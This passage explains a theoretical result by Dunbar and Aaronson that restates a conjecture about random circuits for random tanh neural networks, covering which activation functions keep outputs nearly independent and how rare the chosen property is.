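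They want a version of the conjecture for neural networks, so they looked for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, like those of random circuits. They found that, in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, this requires a nonlinear activation function (the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output) whose average is zero when the sums follow a normal distribution.

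ReLU units fail this test because they never output a negative number. One layer of them turns a correlation of 0 between two inputs into one of about 0.32, and further layers bring it closer to 1. Tanh, which treats positive and negative sums symmetrically, passes, and so does a ReLU unit if we subtract about 0.4 from its output.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, where each input is either 1 or −1. The property they treat as rare is that no input makes all the outputs negative. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have none, so the property isn't rare. V would have to accept an explanation for all of these networks but for no more than 1 per cent of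 networks overall, which is impossible. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would avoid this problem, because a random network would then have about 2^(n/2) such inputs on average, and having none would be an extraordinary coincidence.

They don't take a position on whether their conjecture is true. They also note that random circuits are still better understood in one respect. Their outputs are independent except for an exponentially small error, whereas a network might have to be exponentially wide to achieve this. Trained networks are even further from independence, since training is designed to make their outputs on different inputs depend on one another.
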